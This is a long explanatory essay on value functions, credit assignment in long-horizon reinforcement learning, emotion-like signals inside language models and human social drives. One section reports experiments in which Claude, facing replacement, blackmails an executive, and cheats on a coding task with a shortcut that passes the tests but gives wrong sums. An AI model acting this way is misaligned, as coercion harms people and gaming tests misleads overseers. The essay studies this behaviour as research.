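The critics described so far judged answers to single problems, which a model finishes in minutes. Sutskever's argument for value functions should be strongest on much longer tasks, such as writing a large program or running a business, because a learner graded only at the end gets very few grades. He told Patel that reinforcement learning can use a lot of computing power because the attempts are very long and the model learns relatively little from each.

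### One bit per attempt

A pass-or-fail grade gives the learner at most one bit of information, as much as the result of a fair coin toss. It gives less if the learner could have guessed the result. For a model that succeeds with probability p, the average information in a grade is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass/fail grade gives the model one bit on average when its chance of success, p, is 0.5. At p = 0.01 the average is 0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145, or about 0.08 bits, because 99 grades in 100 only confirm a failure that was almost certain. Showing the model the right answer, which it would have given one time in a hundred, would provide 6.64 bits, about 80 times as much.

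The number of steps does not appear in the formula, but longer tasks usually have lower pass rates. Suppose a model gets each step right 99 percent of the time and a single mistake ruins the attempt:

| Steps in the task | Pass rate | Bits per attempt | Bits per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69 | 50% | 1 | 0.014 |
| 458 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.0002 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.0007 | 0.0000007 |

Real models can correct some of their mistakes, so their pass rates fall more slowly than this, but they still get far less information per token than in pre-training. According to *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, each token of pre-training text can give a model up to about 16 bits of information, or 11 once the model knows how common each token is. A well-trained model gets much less because it can predict most tokens, but it still has something to learn from every token. *How Can LLM RL Work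 Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) adds that a model also takes much longer to write its attempts than to process the same amount of existing text.

Counting bits makes reinforcement learning look worse than it is. Most of the information in a page of text concerns the writer's wording and choice of subject, while all the information in a grade concerns whether the model did what its trainers wanted. Engineers can also choose problems that the model solves about half the time, and move on to harder ones as it improves. If the pass rate is only 1 percent, 85 percent of groups of 16 answers contain no right answer, and the model learns nothing from them under GRPO.

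The grade also doesn't show which steps contributed to it. Suppose a project consists of independent decisions, each of which adds or subtracts one point with equal probability, and the learner sees only the total. In a project with 100 decisions, the other 99 scatter the total by about 10 points around its average. With 10,000 decisions, the scatter is about 100 points. The number of attempts needed to detect the effect of one decision grows with the square of the scatter, so the longer project needs about 100 times as many attempts. Each attempt is also 100 times as long, so the learner needs about 10,000 times as many steps in total. An accurate critic would remove this noise, because the learner could judge each decision by the change in the critic's estimate from just before it to just after.

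### Goals that take ten years

Richard Sutton, who developed temporal-difference learning, thinks people pursue distant goals this way. In a 2025 interview, *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, Patel asked him how an AI system could work toward something like founding a company, where the reward might come once in ten years. Sutton answered with the chess example that Sutskever later used. When founders make progress, they raise their estimate of their chance of success, and this increase immediately rewards the steps that led to it. If signing a first customer, years before any sale of the company, raises a founder's estimate from 0.02 to 0.05, the prediction error is +0.03.

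Such a learner can also learn from attempts it never finishes. A founder who gives up after two years has no sale of the company to learn from, but she has seen which of her decisions brought in customers. If she already knows what customers are worth to a company, she can use this in her next one.

It's less clear how she came to know that. In the four-state chain described earlier, the learner needed four complete runs before its estimate for the first state rose above zero. Few founders sell four companies, and a first-time founder has sold none. Her estimate must come from other people's companies, from smaller projects of her own, and from what she knows about customers in general. Temporal-difference learning explains how she uses the estimate to judge her decisions, but her own record of success is far too short to have produced it.

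Patel raised a similar worry when he asked whether temporal-difference learning takes in enough information for someone starting a new job. Sutton wasn't sure, but said that people learn from more than reward: "We learn from all the data." The agent he described has a policy, a value function, a way of perceiving its current state, and a model that predicts what its actions will lead to. It learns the model from everything it observes, and rewards are a small but crucial part of that data.

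This is a good answer to the one-bit problem, but it depends mostly on the predictive model. The one-bit limit applies to the grade, and an agent observes far more than its grade. A critic that learns only from final grades can't gain more information about success than those grades contain. It can still make better use of that information by combining results from many attempts and applying them at the right step.

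### Errors that add up

Bootstrapping becomes less reliable as tasks get longer, because each estimate also picks up the error of the one it learns from. If every update adds an error of ε (epsilon) in the same direction, the error n steps before the end is

ε(1 + γ + γ² + … + γⁿ⁻¹)

Without discounting, an error of ε per step adds up to nε over n steps. An error of 0.001 per step grows to 1 over a thousand steps, which is the difference in value between certain failure and certain success. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the total error cannot exceed 0.1, but the agent can hardly detect a reward a thousand steps away.

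Errors in different directions would partly cancel, but Q-learning, a common method, tends to produce overestimates. It updates Q(s,a) toward r + γ max Q(s′,a′), where the maximum is over the actions available next. The highest estimate is often one that is too high by chance, and the update passes this error back to the previous step. A learner that waits for the final result avoids this bias, but all the random variation along the way affects its estimates.

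*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tested whether more data would solve the problem, using simulated robots that learned only from recordings and could not try anything out during training. In one task, a robot arm had to move eight cubes into place. Two others were versions of Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a button also switches the lights next to it. In the fourth, a humanoid robot had to walk through a giant maze. The recordings showed robots acting more or less randomly, such as pressing arbitrary buttons. The researchers used between one million and one billion recorded steps, the latter being about 1,000 times the usual amount. They gave the learner exact positions instead of camera images to remove other difficulties.

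None of the four standard methods tested solved all four tasks, even with a billion steps, and all four failed completely on the eight-cube task. Performance often leveled off far below 100 percent. Making the network up to 35 times larger helped on some tasks but was not enough. Bootstrapping can't be the only cause, because one of the four methods only imitates the recordings. But a method that does not bootstrap did much better than the others in the maze.

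A simpler experiment isolated the effect of bootstrapping. In a simulated combination lock, the agent chooses between two actions at each position. One moves it a step forward, and the other sends it back to the start. Park and his colleagues varied the length from 256 to 4,096 positions and compared Q-learning that looks one step ahead with a version that looks 64 steps ahead. As the lock got longer, the one-step learner's performance fell faster. Its value estimates were much less accurate, especially near the start of the lock, even though its prediction errors were about as small as the other learner's. An agent's estimates can therefore be consistent with one another and produce small prediction errors while still being badly wrong.

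### Shortening the horizon

The 64-step learner uses the multi-step version of the temporal-difference rule. Its target, called a multi-step return, is

rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ + γⁿV(sₜ₊ₙ)

With n = 64, a task of 1,000 steps needs a chain of about 16 estimates instead of 1,000, so the error in the example above falls from 1 to about 0.016. But each update then includes the randomness of 64 steps. When the learner uses recordings, it also treats whatever the recorded robot did during those steps as if it were a sensible way to continue.

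Another remedy is hierarchy, in which one policy chooses a subgoal and another chooses the actions to reach it. If subgoals are 32 steps apart, a task of 1,000 steps becomes about 31 subgoal choices, each followed by 32 actions. A founder does something similar when she decides to find a first customer by June and then plans her week.

Both remedies helped in the robot experiments. Multi-step returns alone made one standard method improve more with additional data on many tasks, and raised the level at which it stopped improving. Hierarchy helped on a different set of tasks, and without it the researchers struggled to achieve any success with the eight cubes. Hierarchy helped partly by improving the policy, since even a hierarchical learner with no value function did better than the ordinary version. Park and colleagues combined the two remedies in a method called SHARSA, which proposes several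 subgoals and uses a value function to pick the best. Only SHARSA and a variant had real success on all four tasks, and even they did not master them all.

In the blog post *Q-learning is not yet scalable*, Park writes that these remedies reduce the problem only by a constant factor. If the task becomes ten times as long, a learner with a fixed n has ten times as many estimates in its chain. Park believes that current Q-learning does not scale well to tasks with more than about 100 meaningful decisions, and notes that most of the great successes of reinforcement learning did not use Q-learning.

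One of those successes is AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi. Park is right that it did not use temporal-difference learning, although Sutton told Patel that it did. AlphaZero relied heavily on a value network, but trained it on the final results of games. It is therefore evidence for learned values but not for bootstrapping.

Language models are in a similar position. Their trainers constantly generate new attempts, and the ByteDance researchers got their critic to work by training it on final outcomes. This keeps errors from building up, but it gives up part of what Sutskever hoped for, because such a critic learns nothing from an attempt until it ends. If a task took a week to run, the critic would learn nothing from it during that week.

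### Agents that work in turns

A language agent writes a command or a message, reads the response, and decides what to do next. If it takes 50 turns of 600 tokens each, engineers can treat each turn as one action and assign credit over 50 decisions instead of 30,000 tokens.

In 2024, Yifei Zhou and colleagues built a critic of this kind, which learned the values of whole turns by bootstrapping while the policy still learned token by token. They reported that their method, ArCHer, needed only about a hundredth as many samples as earlier methods. In 2025, Zhou and other colleagues gave the critic a reference solution that the agent could not see. The agent worked with a simulated collaborator on a program or a web page over several turns, and its success rate was about 6 percentage points higher than with other methods for multi-turn training. The reference solution makes it easier for the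 critic to judge a turn, but someone has to supply it.

Critics helped less in other experiments from 2025, in which Zihan Wang and colleagues trained small language models on simple games. In some games, a critic delayed the collapse of training but did not prevent it. In a game with a slippery floor, where moves often go the wrong way at random, training was more stable without a critic, perhaps because the values there are so hard to estimate.

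Lang Feng and colleagues assigned credit to individual turns without a critic. Their method, GiGPO, finds points where several attempts at the same task reached an identical situation, such as the same page of an online shop, and compares how well the attempts went from there. On household tasks in a text-based simulation, a model with 7 billion parameters succeeded about 90 percent of the time with GiGPO, 80 percent with PPO and its critic, and 78 percent with GRPO. A model with 1.5 billion parameters succeeded about 86 percent of the time with GiGPO, 54 percent with PPO, and 73 percent with GRPO.

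GiGPO still estimates values, but it calculates them afresh from each group of attempts instead of storing them. Assigning credit to each turn therefore seems to help, while a separate critic network may help or hurt depending on how well it learns. Household simulations favor GiGPO because they have few distinct situations, and attempts often pass through the same ones. Two attempts at a large software project would almost never reach exactly the same state, so a learner there needs estimates that carry over between similar states, which only a trained network can supply. These experiments also used small models and fairly short tasks.

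### How long a task agents can finish

While researchers disagreed about credit assignment, agents became able to finish much longer tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures task length by how long a human expert needs. It fits a curve to an agent's successes and failures to find the task length at which the agent would succeed half the time (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). For GPT-5, released in August 2025, that length was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026.

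METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is about 17 times GPT-5's task length from the year before.

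The exact lengths are uncertain. The 95 percent interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. As of January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could move the results by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of that analysis, so the rapid growth is much better established than any single figure.

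This progress counts against the view that agents cannot manage long tasks until engineers solve the one-bit problem. It is much weaker evidence on whether value functions helped. The leading companies have not published enough about their training to show whether they used critics. METR's task length also differs from the horizon in reinforcement learning, because it measures human time and agents usually take fewer actions than people do. And a model that finishes a week-long task may never have trained on one. It could have learned planning, testing and debugging on hour-long tasks and combined them, in which case its training did not have to assign credit across a week.

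AI models do less well in ordinary work than on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google released about their own use of AI. The benchmarks implied that the best models in early September could do 26.7-hour tasks with 80 percent reliability. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Some of the gap may come from requests that nobody could have fulfilled, and Naam inferred the 26.7 hours from a general index of ability, not a direct METR measurement. But the research institute Epoch AI also tested six models on its own staff's work, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met its standard for employees.

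METR's update included tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The article explains that reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and math, where a computer can check the answer, and is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm.

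A value function would help with only one of these difficulties, the long wait for results. If it takes three years to find out whether a research direction was worthwhile, a good forecast after three months would be extremely useful. But if nobody can say what makes a philosophical argument good, there is no reward for a value function to learn to predict. Scoring an argument takes few steps, so the models' weakness at it is very unlikely to come from a long horizon.

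### Efficiency and generalization

Sutskever considered poor generalization a deeper problem than inefficient training. He gave the example of a model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second. To explain how such a model could still excel on tests, he described one student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, and another who practices for only 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel both expected the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thought models resembled the first.

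Evolution might explain why people learn to see and move so well, since their ancestors needed those skills for millions of years. Sutskever argued that it can't explain mathematics or programming, because both are too recent. If people also learn these quickly and reliably, they probably have a better general method of learning. That is plausible, but the value function could also contribute. An inborn sense of curiosity or confusion could help someone learn programming even though it evolved for other purposes.

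Sutton agreed with the diagnosis. He told Patel that gradient descent, the standard method for training a network, finds a solution to the problems the network has seen, but nothing in the method makes that solution work well on other problems. He thought that when models do generalize, it is because researchers tinkered until they found a setup that worked. Patel objected that models had gone from failing at basic arithmetic to solving Olympiad problems, and that coding agents were getting better at design, where many solutions are possible. By June 2026, though, Patel doubted that models had become much better at learning from little data. *The sample efficiency black hole* (Patel, 2026) suggests that companies had mostly given them much broader and better data.

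Sutskever's claim that one can do everything without a value function, only more slowly, is easiest to accept when a model can make many attempts, such as trying a programming problem thousands of times in parallel. Nobody can found 10,000 companies to find out which early decisions mattered, so learning that way would be impossible, not just slower. But a value function for founding companies would have the same shortage of outcomes to learn from. It could be accurate only if it generalized from other experience, as the founder's own estimate must. On the tasks where a value function would be most useful, it therefore depends on the ability to generalize, which Sutskever said models lack.

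Researchers could check his ranking by training the same model with and without a good critic until both versions did equally well on the training tasks, then testing both on unfamiliar tasks. If he is right, the version with the critic would need less training but do no better on the unfamiliar tasks. In the ByteDance results, the critic's advantage was confined to mathematics, which is some evidence that he is right but not conclusive.

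## Emotion-like signals in artificial agents and language models

An agent with too few outcomes of its own to learn good values from might adopt judgments that people have already made. Sutskever left open whether a language model could pick up something like emotion from human text in this way. Some researchers have looked for emotion-like signals inside language models, and others have built them into agents by hand.

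### Agents with built-in emotions

*Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017) surveys 52 papers on learning agents with some form of emotion. In some designs, the agent has a need, such as energy, and its emotion reflects how far that need is from its proper level. In others, the emotion comes from appraisals, such as whether an event is new or helps the agent toward its goal. The agent usually doesn't learn its emotions; the designer ties them to quantities the agent already has, such as its value estimates.

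In 2008, Robert Marinier and John Laird built an appraisal-based agent that had to find its way through a maze. It evaluated each step by criteria such as whether the step helped it toward the goal and whether the result was expected. The program combined these appraisals into a positive or negative feeling with a certain intensity, which served as the reward. The agent learned faster than one rewarded only at the goal, because it got feedback at nearly every step.

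This emotion is a reward, and the designers supplied the information in it when they decided what counts as progress. It is easy to write a rule for progress through a maze, but nobody knows how to write one for founding a company.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed a design in which the agent learns part of this for itself. In his 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, an agent tries to keep a cost low, and the cost of a state s has two parts:

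C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

The intrinsic cost (IC) measures immediate discomfort. Engineers set it in advance, and the agent can't change it. The trainable critic (TC) predicts future intrinsic cost, and learns by comparing remembered states with the costs that followed them. To act, the agent imagines the outcomes of several plans and chooses the plan with the lowest total cost.

Suppose a cleaning robot has an intrinsic cost of 10 when its battery is flat and 0 otherwise. It can clean one more room or return to its charger, and neither plan has any intrinsic cost yet. If the robot has often run out of power far from the charger, its critic might predict a cost of 6 for cleaning the extra room and 1 for going back, so it goes back. Without the critic, it would still register a flat battery as bad but would do nothing to avoid one. Similarly, the gamblers with ventromedial damage responded normally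 to losing money but showed no response beforehand.

LeCun compared pain, pleasure and hunger to the intrinsic cost, and fear and elation to the critic's predictions. He expected such agents to have an equivalent of emotions. In his scheme, the first group corresponds to reward and the second to value, with the signs reversed because the agent minimizes a cost. The paper is a proposal and has no results showing that the complete agent would work.

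### Signals that follow success

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, its hidden state, which changes from layer to layer. To find out what information a hidden state contains, researchers often train a probe, a small predictor whose only input is these numbers. They can also change the numbers while the model runs and see whether its behavior changes.

*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024) looks for prediction errors in Llama 3 70B. The model played a text game in which the first choice brought no reward but determined which rewards the second could bring. Its weights stayed fixed, so it could learn only from the record of earlier rounds in its prompt. It often found the best strategy. A learner that passes value back from the second choice to the first matched the model's decisions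 better than one that considers only immediate rewards.

The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a hidden state down into simpler features. One feature had a correlation of 0.58 with the prediction errors of a standard reinforcement learner. When they set this feature to zero, the model played significantly worse. Setting an unrelated feature to zero did not make its play less like the standard learner's. In a second task, Llama had to predict the moves of another learner in a grid. Four features had correlations of at least 0.75 with that learner's errors, and removing them made Llama's predictions significantly worse. A model trained to predict text could thus do something like temporal-difference learning within a single prompt. But the prompt stated the rewards as numbers, and rewards in real life seldom come in that form.

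Other researchers have looked for value estimates on tasks where no reward appears in the text. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. The probe worked about as well when it used fewer than 1 percent of the numbers in the model's hidden state, and they call these numbers value neurons. Before the answer began, the probe's average score across four small models was 0.67. This is the chance that it rates a question the model will get right above one the model will get wrong, so guessing would score 0.5. Question length alone scored 0.62, so the early prediction may consist largely of recognizing hard questions. By the end of the answer, the probe's score was mostly above 0.8.

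Qwen-2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo, a model trained by reinforcement learning, normally solved 75.2 percent of a set of competition math problems. When the researchers zeroed the top 1 percent of value neurons in one layer at a time, it solved an average of 20.3 percent across the four layers they tried. When they zeroed random neurons instead, it solved 74.6 percent. They also tested recall of facts after zeroing value neurons in one layer, and it hardly changed.

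With one layer altered, the model solved only 1.2 percent of the problems. That looks like more damage than the loss of a forecast would cause, since a person who can't tell how well a calculation is going can usually still calculate. Xu and colleagues call their causal evidence preliminary, partly because the deleted neurons may just have unusually large values, which the network could need for many purposes.

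They also trained a probe to detect paragraphs that sharply raised or lowered the chance of a correct answer, and called the neurons it relied on "dopamine neurons". A program used this probe to pick each next paragraph from four candidates. Three models then solved an average of 72.3 percent of the problems, compared with 66.1 percent when the program picked at random. The hidden states therefore contain useful information about progress, although an outside program used it here.

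There is better evidence that models use such information themselves. *The Value Axis* (2026) describes a direction in the hidden states of Qwen3-8B that tracks whether the model's current approach is likely to succeed. Pushing the hidden states along this direction changed the model's confidence on several kinds of task.

*Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) describes an experiment in which Han and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to walk through a maze where one emoji brought a reward and another a penalty. The model's average hidden states for good and bad endings pointed in nearly opposite directions. When the researchers added the "bad" direction to the hidden states during other tasks, the model interrupted sound reasoning with loops of self-doubt, refused more requests and became less confident in its answers. Adding the same direction had the same effects in a copy that had not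 been trained on the maze, so the maze training had apparently connected its rewards to a signal that already existed. That signal may have come from pre-training or from the later training in following instructions, which the copy had also received.

### Values that do not guide choice

An agent can contain a good estimate and still not use it. *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-20B. In one task, the model had to reach a goal on a five-by-five grid but could see only the neighboring cells. The models often got stuck going back and forth, and the smallest did so on 81 percent of the maps. In the other task, the model shopped on a simulated website and received a score between 0 and 1 for how well its purchase matched the instructions.

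The researchers trained probes to rank the available actions by value. On the grid, the probe found the best move while the model preferred a worse one in 34 to 58 percent of situations, depending on the model. The model preferred the best move while the probe missed it in less than 2 percent. In the shop, these figures were about 40 to 44 percent and 8 to 13 percent, respectively.

This resembles the case of Elliot, who could describe the consequences of every option and still not know what to do. But the model may not have computed the answer without using it. The researchers trained the probe on correct rankings, so the probe may combine facts in the hidden state that the model itself never combines. The probe remained accurate where a wall forced a detour, so it was not merely measuring the straight-line distance to the goal.

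Pushing the hidden state in the direction the probe associates with higher value had little consistent effect on the model's choice. Luo and colleagues had more success when they measured how hidden states naturally differ between higher- and lower-value options, then added that difference to the hidden state. In the shop, a controller used the probe to find the better option and this method to push the model toward it, and the average score of Qwen2.5-32B rose from 0.358 to 0.452. A direction that predicts value can thus differ from one that makes the model act on it, so any result that rests on a probe alone warrants caution.

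### Emotion concepts in Claude

The signals described so far concern success. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) from Anthropic's interpretability team looked for emotions directly. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "desperate" or "calm", without using the word itself. They then averaged the hidden states for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions, which gave one vector per emotion. The vectors differed most along an axis that correlated strongly with human ratings of valence (r = 0.81).

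Finding such vectors is weak evidence on its own, because a story about grief will mention tears and funerals even if it never names grief. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reports that one can reproduce much of this evidence by averaging word vectors, which give each word the same numbers in every context. That criticism does not apply to the experiments in which Anthropic's researchers altered Claude's behavior by changing its hidden states.

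In the first of these, Claude chose between pairs from a list of 64 activities, and the researchers calculated an Elo rating for each activity, as chess organizations do for players. Adding the "blissful" vector while Claude read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been evenly matched with another would now win about 77 percent of their comparisons with "blissful" added, or 15 percent with "hostile" added.

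The team also tested misbehavior. In one scenario, Claude plays a company's email assistant that learns it will soon be replaced, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers used an earlier version of the model here, because the final one recognized the test too readily. In another, Claude has to write a function that sums a list of numbers faster than is honestly possible, but it can pass the tests with a shortcut that gives wrong sums for other lists. Adding or subtracting a small amount of two vectors had these effects:

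| Change to the hidden states | Blackmail | Cheating on the summing task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| More "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Less "calm" | 66% | 100% |

With more "desperate", Claude could cheat on the summing task without any sign of emotion in what it wrote.

The "desperate" vector behaved somewhat like a falling value estimate. Without intervention, it grew stronger as Claude's attempts at the summing task failed and weaker once the shortcut passed the tests. But adding either the "happy" or the "sad" vector made blackmail less common. The two should have had opposite effects if the vectors worked by raising or lowering a single estimate of how well things were going. In the maze experiment, Han and colleagues also found that their direction for success and failure was only weakly aligned with an emotional valence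 axis, with a cosine similarity of 0.12, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 no relation.

The vectors also aren't specific to Claude. The same ones become active for a user, a character in a story or the assistant, depending on whose words the model is processing. They track the emotion relevant to the next few words, and Sofroniew and colleagues found no emotional state that persists through a conversation. Pre-training would produce something like this, because predicting what a desperate person will write requires some representation of desperation. But pre-training corrects the model when it predicts the wrong next word, whereas a value function has to be corrected when an attempt turns out better or worse than expected. A character's despair can therefore fit the story but be a poor prediction of how an attempt will turn out.

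The vectors usually track the emotion of a character in the text. When that character is the assistant, they also change what the model does. They responded to prompts in much the same way before and after the model was trained to be an assistant, so most of them probably came from pre-training. This answers part of Sutskever's open question. Human text can give a model signals that influence its choices somewhat as emotions influence people's, but they don't necessarily improve those choices, and desperation made Claude's choices worse.

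### From function to feeling

The Anthropic team calls these patterns functional emotions and does not claim that Claude experiences anything. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) likewise treats such states as a safety matter, separate from the question of consciousness.

The main argument against inferring feeling from value signals is that even very simple systems have them. The learner in the four-state chain had value estimates and prediction errors, but it consisted of four numbers and a rule for changing them, and hardly anyone thinks it felt disappointed. People can also have the estimate without the feeling. As Williams points out, a cool-headed chess player can keep track of who is winning with little pleasure or displeasure. Language models raise a further difficulty because they learned from human descriptions of joy and pain and can reproduce the outward signs of both.

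The opposing argument comes from functionalism, the view that a state is a pain because of what it does, such as capturing attention and driving the sufferer to make it stop. If so, a machine with states that did all of this would be in pain, whatever it was made of. We also rely on function when we conclude that a dog is suffering. Whether a machine could feel pleasure depends partly on what pleasure is. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), language agents probably have no sensory pleasure if it requires a distinctive felt tone. But most philosophers of wellbeing explain sensory pleasure by a person's attitude toward an experience, which makes it more plausible that an artificial agent could have it.

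Williams finds that current studies have tested only part of the function of emotion, and even a functionalist would want evidence of all of it. In one study, Ren and colleagues let models end conversations, and the models tended to do so more often in the kinds of conversation that they reported made them less happy. This resembles an animal escaping something unpleasant, but a model that had only learned which topics are inappropriate might do the same. A person with a headache can also take a painkiller, which removes the pain without changing its cause. None of the three teams, Ren's, Han's and Anthropic's, tested whether a model would act to change its own internal state in this way.

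## How inborn drives attach to concepts learned in life

Language models get their emotion concepts from text written by people who have emotions. A newborn has no such source, so its basic drives must come from its genes. Yet some of the strongest human drives concern things a child learns about only years later.

Sutskever raised this puzzle in his interview with Patel. He found it easy to imagine how evolution made people want food that smells good, because genes can guide the growth of a connection from the nose's chemical sensors to the dopamine neurons. But people also care a lot about their standing with others, and no sensor detects that. To decide whether a remark at dinner was an insult, the brain has to combine the words, the tone, what the speaker knows and much else. Sutskever could not see how genes attach a reward to the result of such a computation. He thought these desires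 evolved fairly recently, so they seem to have been easy to evolve. They are also very reliable, since even people with serious mental or emotional problems tend to have them. He had considered several explanations and found none satisfying.

Patel gave the example of a drive to find a successful partner. This old drive works in both a band of hunters and a law firm, even though success means different things in each.

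The puzzle is about reward more than value. It arises if people want others to think well of them for its own sake. If good standing only helped people get food and protection, an ordinary value function could learn to predict those benefits, and the desire for it would need no special explanation.

### A fixed place in the cortex

Sutskever guessed that evolution might have tied reward to a location in the brain, a set of "GPS coordinates," though he also gave reasons for thinking this false. Neurons in the cortex connect mostly to their neighbors, so those that handle the same task form a region, and most regions are in about the same place in everyone. Whenever neurons at the rewarded location fired, the person would care about whatever they represented.

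Patel objected that in people born blind, other senses take over the cortex that normally handles vision. In 1997, Leonardo Cohen and colleagues showed that they use this tissue for touch, since magnetic pulses to the back of the head made them misread Braille. A reward tied to a spot there would respond to the wrong thing. But Patel would be surprised if blind people didn't want others to like them, even though sighted people judge this partly by looking at faces.

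Sutskever agreed, and thought an even stronger objection came from people who lose half their brain in childhood, usually because surgeons remove it to stop severe epilepsy. Their brain regions all end up in the remaining half. In 2019, Dorit Kliemann and colleagues scanned six adults who had this surgery as children and found the usual large-scale networks in their remaining hemisphere.

These facts rule out a single fixed spot, but location could still matter. If evolution had fixed matching spots on both sides of the brain, a child who lost one would still have the other. The two patients described earlier who injured their frontal lobes as babies never recovered socially, so at least some of the relevant tissue is hard to replace.

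A better objection is that a region is far too coarse. Steven Byrnes, a former physicist who now works on AI safety, gives an example in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). Suppose Jun tells you that Xiu finds you cute. Hearing the same about Fang would involve the same regions and the same kinds of information, but might produce a completely different feeling. Byrnes has been trying to explain human social drives since 2019, and he published a newer version of his answer as a preprint with the same title (2026). Adam Marblestone took up Sutskever's question in a later interview (Patel, *Adam Marblestone*) and thinks Byrnes has essentially answered it.

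### From a skittering shape to a spoken word

Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, and makes up more than 90 percent of the brain's volume. It starts life with more or less random connections and acquires all its knowledge through learning. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes specify its circuits in detail, and it produces rewards, reflexes and hormones. Byrnes points out in *Two subsystems* that the earliest vertebrates already had simple versions of both parts. His division resembles the old theory of a reptilian brain with newer layers on top, which both he and biologists reject.

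Because the cortex learns its concepts, genes cannot determine in advance which neurons will represent a spider, so they cannot wire those neurons to a fear response. The steering subsystem therefore needs its own senses. For vision, it has the superior colliculus, a small midbrain structure that detects simple patterns of shape and motion. In mice, a dark blob that expands in the upper visual field, as an approaching bird does, triggers a circuit for running away.

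People may have a similar detector that makes them flinch when something small and dark skitters toward them. It would also respond to a centipede and would miss a spider that sat still. The flinch brings negative reward, so people learn to avoid situations that lead to it. But this detector cannot explain why people are afraid when someone tells them there is a spider on their back.

Byrnes proposes that inborn drives attach to learned concepts through learned predictors, which he calls thought assessors. Each one receives signals from many neurons in the cortex and predicts one reaction of the steering subsystem, such as the flinch, a fraction of a second ahead. Whether the reaction then occurs shows how good the prediction was. Connections from neurons that helped to predict it get stronger, and the others get weaker.

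A simple learning rule shows how this could work. Suppose the flinch predictor gets input from only two concepts, "spider" and "cellar", and its prediction p is the sum of the weights w of whichever concepts are active. After each event, every active weight changes by

w ← w + 0.4(s − p)

Here s is 1 if the person flinched and 0 otherwise. Both weights start at 0:

| Event | Flinch (s) | Prediction (p) | Weight of "spider" afterward | Weight of "cellar" afterward |
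|---|---|---|---|---|
| A spider skitters across the cellar | 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| The cellar, no spider | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| A spider skitters across the garden | 1 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| The cellar, no spider | 0 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.14 |

Now a friend says there is a spider on the person's back. The detector in the midbrain has nothing to respond to, but the words activate the concept, and the prediction is 0.64. Byrnes proposes that the steering subsystem can react to the prediction alone. If it does so whenever the prediction exceeds 0.5, the person flinches at the sentence but can walk into the cellar calmly. The genes supplied only a crude detector and a place for the predictor to send its output, while the cortex supplied the concept and its links to the word, to pictures and to cobwebs.

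Learning the right association depends on attention, because the cortex may be occupied with something else when the spider appears. In Byrnes's example, someone is daydreaming about Taylor Swift, and without a safeguard the predictor would connect her with the fright. Byrnes suggests that the midbrain first forces attention onto the spider, and that the predictor learns only while attention is on what the eyes see.

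If a prediction can trigger the reaction it predicts, it might keep confirming itself forever. In Byrnes's model, the steering subsystem can therefore overrule its predictors. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* describes a small child who meets an unfamiliar adult. Inborn detectors register an adult, no predictor signals safety, and the child is scared. If the visitor stays and plays and nothing bad happens, other inborn circuits end the fear. This corrects the predictors, so the next time, the child expects to feel relaxed. Byrnes uses this example to illustrate the mechanism and does not insist that children's fear of strangers works this way.

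### Which predictor is the value function

Byrnes thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of thought assessors. One of them, the value function, predicts valence, which is the steering subsystem's overall assessment of how good or bad a thought is. The others predict reactions such as goosebumps, tears, laughter or running away, or sensations such as the taste of salt. They are also learned predictors, but they don't predict the return, so they are value functions only in a loose sense.

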